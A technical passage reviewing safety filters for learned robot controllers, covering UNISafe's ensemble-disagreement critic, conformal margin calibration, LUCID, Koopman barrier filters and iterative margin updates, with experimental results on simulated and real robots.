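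The critic then learns from the discounted safety Bellman equation with $\tilde l$ in place of $l$. That equation values a run by its worst moment, so a single step with disagreement above the threshold lowers the value of the states before it. A car that is ten steps from an unfamiliar area and can no longer turn away already has a negative value, even if the disagreement at its present position is low. Seo and colleagues use a final discount factor of 0.9999, which would give the runaway car from the earlier example a value of about −0.98, close to its true value of −1.

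On the robot, the filter blocks the task policy's action if the disagreement about that action exceeds $\epsilon$, or if the critic's value for the predicted next state is at or below a small margin $\delta$. Conformal calibration sets only $\epsilon$, while $\delta$ is a fixed number, 0.1 in one experiment and 0.05 in another. Seo and colleagues also describe a version that stops the robot and asks for human help if the disagreement about the backup policy's action also exceeds $\epsilon$.

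### What the conformal threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues calibrate $\epsilon$ on held-out runs from the same source as the training data. For each run, they find the disagreement level that at most 5 percent of its steps exceed. In the simulated-car task, they use 500 runs and set $\epsilon$ to the 476th smallest of these levels.

For a new run from the same source, there is at least a 95 percent chance that no more than 5 percent of its steps exceed $\epsilon$, or at most five false alarms in a run of 100 steps. The filter therefore seldom flags steps in familiar runs.

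The calibration guarantee does not limit how often the filter misses unfamiliar danger. Limiting those misses through calibration would require a representative sample of unfamiliar situations, which the engineer does not have. If a random number replaced the ensemble's disagreement, the same calibration would give the same guarantee, but the alarm would miss almost every unfamiliar step. An infinite threshold would also satisfy the guarantee, because it would never raise an alarm.

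Calibrating on recorded hazards, as Mootz and colleagues do, limits how often a filter accepts danger only if new hazards resemble the recorded ones.

### The simulated car

Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a Dubins car that fails when it moves more than 0.6 meters from a center line. The 1,000 training runs never entered the failure region, so disagreement was the only signal that could identify it. A grid solver computed the true safety values for comparison.

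| Threshold | Safe states scored as safe (true positive rate) | Unsafe states scored as unsafe (true negative rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below calibrated | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Calibrated | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 above calibrated | 0.98 | 0.43 |

At the calibrated threshold, the critic accepted only 5 percent of unsafe states. With the threshold 0.3 higher, it accepted 57 percent. The conformal guarantee also holds at the higher threshold, because that threshold flags even fewer familiar steps. The low acceptance rate at the calibrated threshold is therefore an experimental finding about this ensemble and task, not a consequence of the guarantee.

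The test also confirmed that checking only the predicted state is not enough. A detector that estimated how common each latent state was in the training data led to a true negative rate of 0.56. When the estimate also included the action, the rate rose to 0.87.

In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training data consisted of 1,000 careful runs and 50 random ones. A plain latent filter, which uses no uncertainty estimate, classified 30 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 percent for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe's backup policy kept the car safe 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the plain filter's. Over all roughly 10,000 safe starting positions, the rates were 97 percent for UNISafe and 98 percent for the plain filter. UNISafe's advantage in classifying states also disappeared when the training data included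 500 random runs, because the data then covered the dangerous area well.

### Blocks and Jenga

In the next task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 runs, including failures, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starts. A test run counted as unfinished if time ran out before it succeeded or failed.

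| Controller | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | none |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The total-variance version uses the variance of the members' mean predictions, which mixes ignorance with noise. Its failure rate was 2 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but it left 28 percent of tasks unfinished. In this task, separating ignorance from noise mainly helped the robot finish its work.

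However, the divergence did not always prevent unfinished tasks. With a different task policy, trained to imitate successful runs, UNISafe cut failures from 44 percent without a filter to 15 percent, but left 28 percent of tasks unfinished. The plain filter increased failures to 51 percent.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 720 runs, including 90 failures. Seo and colleagues then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, with each filter able to intervene. The tower fell in 8 percent of the replays with UNISafe and in 82 percent with the plain filter, even though the plain filter had a larger margin (0.2 versus 0.05).

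This is strong evidence that UNISafe can prevent real failures, because the experimenters counted actual collapses. But every replay came from a failed run, so the test doesn't show how often UNISafe interrupts runs that would have succeeded.

### Familiar situations with wrong predictions

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can mispredict a familiar step, and that the separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. They kept the two separate because the latent states keep changing while a world model trains, which makes it difficult to train an ensemble alongside it.

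Low disagreement can also hide an error that all members share, as with ensembles of critics. Here every member works with latent states from the same encoder, so none can use information the encoder has discarded. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something the robot needs to know to act safely.

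Mootz and colleagues measure the effect of such a loss. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and compute the overlap, which is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains a hazard. If the overlap is 15 percent, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 15 percent of the safe steps to refuse every recorded hazard. A filter that distinguishes between steps within a cell can do better, but no filter can separate a safe step from a hazard if their latent states and actions are identical.

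Disagreement can also stay low when the environment changes. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on normal drives of a Dubins car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement hardly changed when the car entered this area and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The ensemble members probably agreed on a wrong prediction because the car's position and steering command still resembled the training data. ACoFi's TD residual stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, and that car also crashed.

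Disagreement can also miss errors in predictions over many steps. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the type of world model that UNISafe uses on four simulated control tasks. They started 50-step predictions from unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with those from the simulator. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar runs, while the position error kept growing. The predicted runs tended to drift toward states common in the training data, whether or not the real system would have gone there.

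This drift does less harm in UNISafe if the disagreement at the first unfamiliar step exceeds the threshold, because the critic's equation scores a run by its worst moment. But if the disagreement stays just below the threshold at every step, the run can end in a familiar, safe-looking state that the real robot would never reach, and the critic learns from that run without any alarm.

### Unfamiliar situations that are safe

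UNISafe treats unfamiliarity as failure. Huriot and colleagues object that this can be overly conservative because it keeps a robot out of unseen areas even when they are harmless.

In the round-obstacle experiment, for example, the car could avoid the obstacle by leaving the square area that the training data covered. The space outside was safe but unfamiliar. To prevent excessive caution, Seo and colleagues used the car's true position from the simulator to turn off the disagreement penalty outside the square. An engineer with a real robot would usually not know in advance which unfamiliar places are safe.

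Cao and Bansal found a similar problem when a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They altered the time between steps or delayed the camera images so that the world model's predictions no longer matched the observations. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these conditions, but it often left the task unfinished. The filter repeatedly classified the arm's state as unfamiliar and handed control to the backup policy, until the arm stalled.

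### Using observed prediction errors

Cao and Bansal's own filter responds to prediction errors the robot has observed. ACI turns the gaps between predicted and observed latent states into a radius, and the filter uses the critic's lowest value within that radius of the next predicted state. The margin therefore grows after bad predictions, and it is larger where the critic's value falls quickly near the predicted state.

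On the slippery area, the prediction error rose at once and the car turned away in time. Cao and Bansal also replayed recorded runs on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many failures when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan. When the camera images were out of date, the new filter rescued twice as many failed runs as the best older filter.

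The coverage guarantee is much weaker than these results. At the hardware settings, it gives at least a 75 percent chance that the prediction error exceeds the radius on no more than 45 percent of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. The critic can also be wrong within the radius, since it learned from the same faulty world model. And the filter can react only after a bad prediction, which may be too late if the first bad prediction occurs at the accident itself.

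### Searching for the worst plausible outcome

UNISafe deliberately ignores noise, so its critic judges an action by the expected safety value of the next state. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this with a method called LUCID. During the critic's training, a second network shifts each predicted next state toward the least safe outcome. One conformal threshold limits how far the shifted state can be from the original prediction, and another excludes latent states that look unfamiliar.

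LUCID rejects unfamiliar outcomes as implausible, whereas UNISafe treats unfamiliar steps as dangerous. For a Dubins car with random disturbances to its position, LUCID wrongly classified 2 percent of safe states as unsafe. Without the limit on unfamiliar states, it misclassified 76 percent, because the second network could produce physically impossible disasters.

With the other limit at its calibrated value, LUCID scored 7 percent of unsafe states as safe. Halving the limit raised this to 27 percent, and doubling it made the filter reject 73 percent of safe states.

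Seo and Bajcsy then had a simulated arm tip one block onto another while the sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness varied. The task policy failed in 54 percent of runs without a filter, 54 percent with a filter that used average predictions, and 19 percent with LUCID. On a real arm that slid fried eggs from a spatula onto a plate, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

LUCID's conformal guarantee covers recorded runs like those used for calibration. Seo and Bajcsy warn that the guarantee may weaken as the second network pushes predictions away from those runs. They also warn that the search cannot find outcomes the world model never learned to represent.

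*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a learned world model a smaller role, using its risk estimates only to rank proposed actions. A separate shield rejects any action that violates explicit limits on the robot's geometry and motion, whatever its estimated risk. In simulation, the task completion rate was 7 percentage points higher with this combination than with the shield alone, and the rate of missed collisions fell from 21 to 14 percent. The shield's guarantee does not depend on the learned model, but it requires an accurate description of the robot and correct information about which space is free, so the shield would also miss an obstacle in a sensor's blind spot.

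## A margin calibrated on one policy and used on another

A conformal margin covers new runs that resemble the calibration runs. If an engineer calibrates the margin and then trains a task policy, the new runs can differ greatly from the calibration runs, because training changes which actions the robot takes. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) measures how much this reduces coverage on simulated quadrotors and running robots.

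The residual in their filter is the gap between the next state predicted by a learned model of the robot's motion and the next state the simulator produced. It is not a TD residual, and the filter contains no value function. The result still matters for safety critics because an engineer would set a critic's margin in the same way, as a high quantile of errors recorded under one policy. Whatever the learned function predicts, that margin is valid only if later errors come from the same distribution. The test is also more favorable to the margin than ACoFi's setting because an observed state does not contain the model's own mistakes, so the failures below can't come from checking a model against its own predictions.

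The current version of the paper replaces two earlier ones. Kushwaha and Biron audited their study, repeated it in full and withdrew several claims. One was that the margin, computed before training, predicts how well the filter will work. Another was a 96.8 percent reduction in violations on a quadrotor task, which they had measured from starting positions that the benchmark had silently placed outside the angle limit. They also dropped their conformal safety theorems. The theorems assumed exchangeability between calibration and deployment and required a quantile that does not exist for calibration sets as small as theirs.

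### A barrier condition on a linear model

The filter relies on a control barrier function, a formula $h(x)$ that is positive while the robot is within a limit. For a quadrotor that must stay above a floor, $h$ can simply be its height above the floor. Unlike a critic's score, this number doesn't look ahead. The filter keeps the robot safe by limiting how fast $h$ may fall:

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$$

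With $\eta = 0.5$, a quadrotor 40 centimeters above the floor may sink to 20 centimeters in the next step, then to 10, and so on without ever reaching the floor.

To check this condition before acting, the filter has to predict the next state. Koopman methods make the prediction linear by adding further quantities to the state. Suppose air resistance slows a robot in proportion to the square of its speed. The next speed is not a linear function of the present speed, but it is a linear function of the speed and its square. The model must then predict the square as well, which requires still higher powers, so any finite list gives only an approximation. Kushwaha and Biron add between 64 and 256 functions on the quadrotors and running robots, each of which depends on the distance from a reference state. The enlarged state $z$ follows

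$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t + r_t$$

Regression on recorded steps gives the matrices $A$ and $B$, and $r_t$ is the residual. Since $z$ still contains the original state, a limit on height or speed has the form $h = c^\top z + d$, and its predicted next value is linear in the action $u$. The filter can therefore take less than a fifth of a millisecond to find the permitted action closest to the one the task policy proposed. It adjusts the action instead of handing over to a backup policy.

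The margin $\rho$ is the 95th percentile of $|c^\top r|$ on held-out episodes, so it counts only the part of the error that affects the limit. The filter requires

$$c^\top (A z_t + B u_t) + d \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(z_t) + \rho$$

At a height of 40 centimeters, with $\eta = 0.5$ and a margin of 3 centimeters, the predicted next height must be at least 23 centimeters. If the model is 2 centimeters too optimistic, the quadrotor ends up at 21 centimeters or higher, and the barrier condition still holds.

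Each limit has its own inequality and its own margin. Thrust changes a quadrotor's speed before it changes its height, so the filter also limits a combination of height and speed. When no action satisfies every inequality, the filter allows some shortfall, called slack, and the guarantee does not hold for that step.

### Coverage on trained policies

Kushwaha and Biron first collected data with a trained policy, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05 to its actions. On held-out episodes of that policy, the margins reached their target coverage of 0.95. On other policies trained for the same tasks, coverage was as low as 0.03 for a quadrotor and below 0.005 for HalfCheetah. Coverage fell the more a policy's actions differed from those of the policy used to collect the data.

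The table gives the median and the lowest coverage among the policies trained for each task. The "more noise" columns are for models refitted to data with much noisier actions. A 2D quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane, and "Walker" is the two-legged Walker2d.

| Task | Median: little noise | Median: more noise | Lowest: little noise | Lowest: more noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, holding a position | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
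| 2D quadrotor, following a path | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 3D quadrotor, holding a position | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 3D quadrotor, following a path | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Walker | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

For a typical policy on the 3D path task, the residual exceeded the original margin on 69 percent of steps instead of the intended 5 percent. Each policy's figure is itself a median over its limits, so for some limits the residual exceeded the margin even more often.

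### Why the model looked accurate

The policy that collected the data chose its actions based on the state and varied them too little between similar states, so the data can't be used to separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state.

Suppose a quadrotor's vertical speed changes from $v$ to $v + 0.5u$ at each step, where $u$ is the thrust, and the policy always chooses $u = -v$, so the speed halves every time. A model that predicts a next speed of $0.2v - 0.3u$ has the wrong sign for the effect of thrust. It still fits every recorded step perfectly, including the held-out ones, because when $u = -v$ it predicts $0.2v + 0.3v = 0.5v$.

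Under any other policy, the model's error is

$$(v + 0.5u) - (0.2v - 0.3u) = 0.8\,\big(u - (-v)\big)$$

This residual is 0.8 times the distance between the action taken and the action the collecting policy would have chosen. It is zero on the calibration data and grows as a new policy departs from the old one. Coverage in the experiments likewise fell as the policies diverged.

Control engineers have long known about this problem. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give an example with the same structure and note that knowing the controller's formula doesn't help. They also say that an engineer generally can't tell from the data afterward whether the fitted model is right. In *System Identification, Lecture 8*, Pelckmans (2010) describes two cures, adding an outside signal to the actions or switching between different controllers while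 collecting data. If the policy in the example chose $u = -0.5v$ half the time, the true speed would fall to $0.75v$ on those steps while the wrong model predicted $0.35v$, so the data would rule that model out.

The small noise in the first quadrotor data was an outside signal of this kind, so the data contained some information about each motor's effect. But in ordinary regression, the uncertainty of an estimated effect is inversely proportional to the size of the independent variation. Noise of 0.02 therefore leaves the estimate 15 times as uncertain as noise of 0.3, and the model's other errors can easily outweigh it. In one fitted quadrotor model, a motor's estimated effect had the wrong sign. A filter that corrects actions with such a model will adjust that motor in the wrong direction. The held-out residuals did not reveal the error, because the held-out episodes came from the same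 policy.

Neural networks have the same difficulty. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), models fitted directly to data with little outside variation passed a test under feedback control but failed to predict the system's behavior without that control. A safety critic that scores actions is vulnerable to a similar problem. If careful drivers always brake near an obstacle, their logs provide little evidence about the correct score for not braking there.

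### Enlarging the margin or refitting the model

An engineer who finds low coverage could keep the model and recalibrate the margin on the new policy. When Kushwaha and Biron did this, coverage recovered, but the margins became 5 to 13 times larger. They divide the correction the actuators can make by the margin, and treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. With the larger margins, the ratio dropped to 0.71 in one case and 1.9 in another. At 0.71, the margin requires more correction than the actuators can deliver. Recalibrating also doesn't repair the model, so if the model has the wrong sign for a motor's effect, a larger margin makes the filter push harder in the wrong direction.

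Fitting the model to the distant policy's own data worked much better, with coverage of 0.96 on that policy's held-out episodes, so the distant policy was no harder to model than the original one. But an engineer can't do this in advance, because the policy doesn't exist until training ends, and a filter with a new model and margin would lead to another policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calls this dependence circular.

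A more practical remedy is to vary the actions more from the start. Kushwaha and Biron raised the noise to 0.3 and refitted every model they had built from a policy's data. Median coverage on the quadrotors rose to between 0.88 and 0.96. When they collected the data twice more with different random seeds, the quadrotor medians ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular dataset.

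The refitted models also included other repairs, one of which was to treat angles as positions on a circle. Strong noise occasionally made a quadrotor tumble, and in one episode its heading passed from $\pi$ to $-\pi$. This appeared in the data as a jump of 6.15 radians in a single step, which distorted the entire fit before the repair. Tumbling does no damage in a simulator, but on real hardware the engineer would have to weigh the information from varied actions against the danger of taking them.

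A model with good coverage can still be wrong about the effect of each motor. For the 3D quadrotor holding a position, all three data collections gave a median coverage of at least 0.95, but one of the resulting models had errors of −31 to +22 percent in the motors' vertical effects, compared with −16 to +5 percent for the model used in the main experiments. The lowest coverages in the table also remained poor for some tasks. Kushwaha and Biron attribute them to the most extreme policies, which drive the actuators to their limits.

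With the extra noise, median coverage on the running robots rose to only 0.64 on Walker and 0.53 on HalfCheetah, far below the target. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, states that a standard fitting method finds the true system despite feedback when the data are informative and the model is flexible enough to describe the system. Noise helps only with the first condition. A foot that strikes the ground changes the robot's motion abruptly, and Kushwaha and Biron conclude that their list of functions doesn't capture such contacts.

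The simpler Point robot pushes itself in whichever direction it faces, so no fixed matrix $B$ can describe the effect of a push. With a $B$ that depended on the heading, the margins covered between 97 and 99.9 percent of the residuals, even on policies whose actions differed strongly from those in the data.

### Letting the margin adapt during training

For Walker and HalfCheetah, Kushwaha and Biron updated the margin from the residuals after every step while the policy trained. They used the quantile-tracking rule described earlier with a target miss rate of 5 percent, so a miss widened the margin 19 times as much as a success narrowed it. They froze the margin at the end of training.

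Both robots have a speed limit, and the simulator records every step on which they exceed it. The table compares this filter with one that kept the calibrated margin fixed. It also includes the same learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), without a filter and with a penalty for violations in its reward. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Controller | Walker: violating steps | Walker: return | HalfCheetah: violating steps | HalfCheetah: return |
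|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, margin adapted during training | 2.4% | 2,540 | 0.0% | 2,710 |
| Filter, fixed margin | 31.9% | 3,095 | 72.3% | 3,219 |
| SAC without a filter | 87.9% | 4,347 | 98.1% | 10,194 |
| SAC with a reward penalty | 0.0% | 2,697 | 0.0% | 2,751 |

This is stronger evidence for adaptive margins than the ACoFi experiments, because the two filters differ only in how they set the margin and the simulator counted actual violations. The adapted margin reduced the return by 18 percent on Walker and 16 percent on HalfCheetah, which is a modest loss for such a large drop in violations.

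The learner probably helps make the fixed margin fail. Its reward increases with speed, so it gains from any action whose effect on speed the model underestimates, and it has a million training steps in which to find such actions. A margin that grows with the residuals reduces that gain.

The result supports adapting the margin to measured errors, which differ from a critic's TD residuals. The adaptation was also slow. With a step size of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 misses in a row would widen the margin by less than 0.05 in the barrier's own units. This is fast enough to follow a policy through a million training steps, but too slow to respond to a sudden change within one run. The long-run guarantee covers the training run as a whole, not the finished policy with its frozen margin.

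The adapted filter also didn't beat the much simpler reward penalty, which had no violations on either robot and a slightly higher return. Adaptation made up for the filter's poor model on these two robots, but an engineer who only wanted them to keep to the speed limit could have used the penalty instead. On a task where a cart must balance a pole, however, 6 percent of episodes with the penalty violated a limit, while the filter had no violations.

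### Where a miss does harm

Low coverage is dangerous only when the robot is close to a limit. In the earlier example, the quadrotor is at 40 centimeters and its next height must be at least 20 centimeters. If the filter predicts 38 centimeters for the chosen action, the barrier condition fails only if that prediction is more than 18 centimeters too high, which is six times the 3-centimeter margin. If it predicts 23 centimeters, any overestimate above 3 centimeters violates the condition.

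Kushwaha and Biron call a step near-active if some limit has less room to spare than its margin. With the refitted models, at most 3 percent of the quadrotors' steps were near-active. On the two tasks that had near-active steps, coverage on those steps was between 0.92 and 0.96. The barrier condition failed on at most 0.1 percent of all steps. The 2D quadrotor that followed a path had an overall median coverage of only 0.88, but none of its 250 test episodes violated a limit that the filter protected, compared with 39 percent of episodes without the filter.

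The running robots spend most of their time near the limit, because the reward favors the speed that the limit restricts. On Walker, 69 percent of steps were near-active, and on HalfCheetah 99 percent. The adapted margins reached their target on these steps, with coverage of 0.97 and 0.95, but the condition still failed on 1.9 and 4.8 percent of all steps because so many were close to the limit. The condition can fail without a violation, since the speed may rise faster than the condition permits and still stay below the limit. HalfCheetah's violation rate was 0.0 percent despite these failures.

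Coverage applies only to the limits written into the filter. The 3D quadrotors never violated a protected limit in the standard tests, but they broke other limits on speed, angle or rotation on 6.3 percent of steps when holding a position and 12.6 percent when following a path. These rates were close to those without a filter.

### A heavier quadrotor and a corridor

Some failures have little to do with the quality of the learned model. Kushwaha and Biron made the simulated quadrotors 5 percent heavier without updating the filter to account for the change. On both 3D tasks, every episode with the filter ended in a violation. SAC without a filter also failed every time, while SAC with a reward penalty failed in 65 percent of episodes on one task and 73 percent on the other.

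To test whether the Koopman model was to blame, the researchers replaced it with the benchmark's own equations of motion, whose one-step error was 10 to 1,000 times smaller. The heavier quadrotor still sank below the height limit in every episode. The more accurate model made a clear difference only when the quadrotor was 5 percent lighter and had to hold a position in 3D. In that case, it reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 26 to 4 percent.

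The better equations describe a quadrotor of normal weight, so they too overestimate the lift of a heavy one. The motors' thrust can vary by only 10 percent around the level that keeps a normal quadrotor hovering, and the extra weight uses up half of that 10 percent. If a normal quadrotor is sinking at half a meter per second, full thrust can stop it within about 13 centimeters. The heavier one needs about 27 centimeters, so a filter that assumes the normal weight may start braking too late.

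A larger margin makes the filter brake earlier. Kushwaha and Biron searched for margins that would pass a test on fresh episodes with mixed disturbances, and for the 3D quadrotors they found margins two to eight times the original. With these, only 0 to 16 percent of the episodes with heavier quadrotors remained unsafe, so the motors were usually strong enough if the filter acted in time. Enlarging the margin can work here because the model's only error is in the size of the motors' effect, whereas in the earlier case it had a motor's direction wrong. But the engineer has to include heavier quadrotors in the tests to learn that the margin should be larger.

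No margin helped with the pole-balancing cart when its actions took effect one step late. Again with either model, 93 percent of episodes were unsafe on one task and all of them were unsafe on the other.

The Point robot failed for a different reason on the Run 0 task, even though its margins had excellent coverage. To avoid the walls of the corridor it runs along, the robot must first turn and then push. The filter checks only one step ahead, so it can't plan the turn. It had to allow slack on 10.6 percent of steps, and 26 percent of episodes were unsafe, compared with 67 percent without a filter. Increasing the margins to as much as eight times their original size only increased the slack. A safety critic is in principle better suited to such a corridor, because its score reflects everything that can happen later.

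## Restoring the guarantee when the margin changes the controller

More varied data repaired most of the quadrotor margins in those experiments. But a margin can become invalid even if nobody retrains the task policy, because the margin itself affects when the filter intervenes. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) describe this problem as circular. The margin shapes the controller, the controller determines which states the robot visits, and those states determine the errors the margin must cover. Split conformal prediction gives a valid margin for an existing controller, but here the engineer has to choose the margin before the controller exists.

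### A margin that causes the failure

Their first example shows how calibration can make a safe system fail every time. The state is a single number $x$, and the system is safe while $x$ is at least 0. The filter's model predicts that $x$ changes at the rate $u$, the control input. The true rate is $-(1+x)u$, so a positive input lowers $x$ toward the safety limit, while the model predicts that it raises $x$.

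During calibration, the input stays at −0.3 for two seconds, and the runs start at random points between 0 and 1. A negative input makes $x$ rise, so every run is safe. The model error at any moment is the gap between the predicted and true rates, $(2+x)\,|u|$, and each run contributes its largest error. These errors range from 0.85 to 1.39, and their 90 percent quantile is

$$\rho = 0.3\,\big(1 + 1.9\,e^{0.6}\big) \approx 1.34$$

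The filter uses $\rho$ as the margin in a barrier condition like the one for the quadrotors. It allows only inputs that satisfy

$$u \ \ge\ 1.34 - 0.5x$$

At $x = 1$, the old input of −0.3 is too low, so the filter raises it to 0.84. The model predicts that $x$ will rise at 0.84 per second, but it actually falls at 1.68 per second. The filter raises the input further as $x$ approaches the limit, and $x$ drops below 0 after about 0.63 seconds. Runs that start closer to the limit fail sooner. No run stays safe, and the largest error in each run is between 2.68 and 2.73, at least twice the margin.

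Without a margin, the condition would be $u \ge -0.5x$, so the filter would never choose a positive input and every run would be safe. Recalibrating on the failed runs would make things worse by raising the margin to 2.73, and the errors under that margin would range from 5.5 to 6.7. Each round of recalibration at least doubles the margin, and a larger margin only pushes the system harder toward failure.

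### Updating the margin with a reserve

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose updating the margin in rounds, with a reserve for the effect of each change. In round $j$, the engineer runs the filter with margin $\rho_j$ from fresh starting points, records the largest model error in each run, and takes a high quantile $q_j$ of these errors. This quantile is valid only for the current filter.

To restore the guarantee, they use adversarially robust conformal prediction, a variant for data that an adversary may have altered to a limited extent. If the alteration can raise an error by at most $M$, adding $M$ to the quantile restores the coverage. Here the alteration is the change of filter, so $M$, the "distribution shift budget", is a limit on how much the new filter could increase the largest error in a run from the same starting point.

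The budget depends on the new margin, which the engineer has yet to choose. Suppose that changing the margin by one unit changes the largest error in any run by at most $\kappa$. The new margin then has to satisfy

$$\rho_{j+1} \ \ge\ q_j + \kappa\,|\rho_{j+1} - \rho_j|$$

For $\kappa < 1$, the smallest solution is

$$\rho_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j - \kappa \rho_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \ge \rho_j \\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j + \kappa \rho_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j < \rho_j \end{cases}$$

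Suppose the current margin is 2.0 and $\kappa = 0.3$. If the quantile is 1.6, the new margin is 1.69, which leaves 0.09 in reserve in case the change itself increases the errors. If the quantile is 2.2, the new margin is 2.29. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the new margins for the same quantiles would be 1.78 and 3.0. Another version of the rule compares the two filters' actions instead of their margins. It requires a numerical search but can use a smaller reserve.

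With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration runs, at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the next round's runs stay within the new margin. Those runs are safe if the filter can always satisfy its barrier condition. This guarantee requires a higher quantile than ordinary split conformal prediction. With 200 runs, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $q_j$ is the 198th smallest error instead of the 181st.

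If $\kappa < 1$, at most one margin equals the quantile of the errors that occur when it is used. The proof that the updates approach this margin requires $\kappa < 1/3$, because one update can multiply the distance to it by up to $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$. At $\kappa = 0.3$, this factor is 6/7, and the updates may settle at a margin that is off by up to ten times the error in the estimated quantile.

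In the one-dimensional example, $\kappa$ is at least 2, because a run that starts at $x = 0$ with a margin above 1 has an error of twice the margin. Neither version of the rule then has a solution, so an engineer who knew $\kappa$ would at least know that no update is safe.

But $\kappa$ is hard to determine. The general formula contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of a run. If nearby runs can separate exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, this factor is about 163,000 for a 12-second run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead. In their experiments, they set $\kappa$ to 0.3, 0.6 or 0.8 without explaining how they chose these values.

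### Three simulated tasks

In the first task, a motor has to keep a pendulum upright. A run succeeds if the pendulum approaches the upright position fast enough. In the second, a robot crosses a maze of 17 round obstacles and veers away from its predicted direction when it gets close to them. The table compares four ways of choosing the margin, each meant to cover 90 percent of runs. A run is covered if its largest model error stays within the margin.

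| Task | How the margin was chosen | Final margin | Runs covered | Successful or safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No margin | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| Pendulum | Calibrated once | 0.527 | 98% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Recalibrated without a reserve | 0.527 | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Updated with a reserve | 0.528 | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | No margin | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| Maze | Calibrated once | 2.246 | 67% | 100% |
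| Maze | Recalibrated without a reserve | 2.336 | 87% | 100% |
| Maze | Updated with a reserve | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The circle hardly affected the pendulum. In the maze, it reduced coverage to well below the target, and the reserve restored it. But all three margins kept every maze run safe, so the experiment doesn't show that restoring coverage prevents collisions.

Repeated updates had a different benefit in the third task, where a quadcopter had to fly between columns. A large margin made it stop and start abruptly, which increased the model error. With the initial margin of 2, it tried to avoid the columns altogether. A single calibration reduced the margin to 0.671, but the quadcopter still got stuck. Repeated updates reduced the margin enough for it to fly through at the required distance from the columns.

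The guarantee applies to each round separately. The maze experiment had 19 updates at $\delta = 0.05$, so the union bound guarantees only a 5 percent chance that all of them were valid.

### Testing candidate margins in a fixed order

An engineer can avoid estimating $\kappa$ by counting failures under each candidate margin. Kushwaha and Biron do this in the second half of their quadrotor study, whose current version has the title *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*. Their procedure has four steps:

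1. Freeze the task policy and the filter. Choose the acceptable risk $\alpha$, the error probability $\delta$, the number of episodes $n$ and a list of margins, usually from largest to smallest.
2. Run $n$ fresh episodes with the first margin and count the unsafe ones.
3. If the margin passes an exact binomial test, run $n$ new episodes with the next one.
4. Stop at the first margin that fails, and use the last one that passed.

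A margin passes if a filter with a true risk of $\alpha$ would have no more unsafe episodes than the margin had in testing with probability at most $\delta$. With 200 episodes and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5 percent, such a filter has ten unsafe episodes on average. It has four or fewer with probability 2.6 percent and five or fewer with probability 6.2 percent, so a margin passes only if it had at most four. The limit is one unsafe episode for 100 episodes and eight for 300.

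This is the binomial bound from the certificate for the highway filters. It needs a correction when an engineer tries several margins, because if six margins each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 26 percent of the time.

The fixed order avoids this problem. The procedure can return a margin that is too risky only if the first margin on the list with true risk above $\alpha$ is tested and passes. That margin is tested on fresh episodes, so the chance that it passes is at most $\delta$, however many risky margins come later. The proof makes no assumption about the model's accuracy and does not require larger margins to be safer. The circle is no longer a problem, because each margin is tested on the states that it produces.

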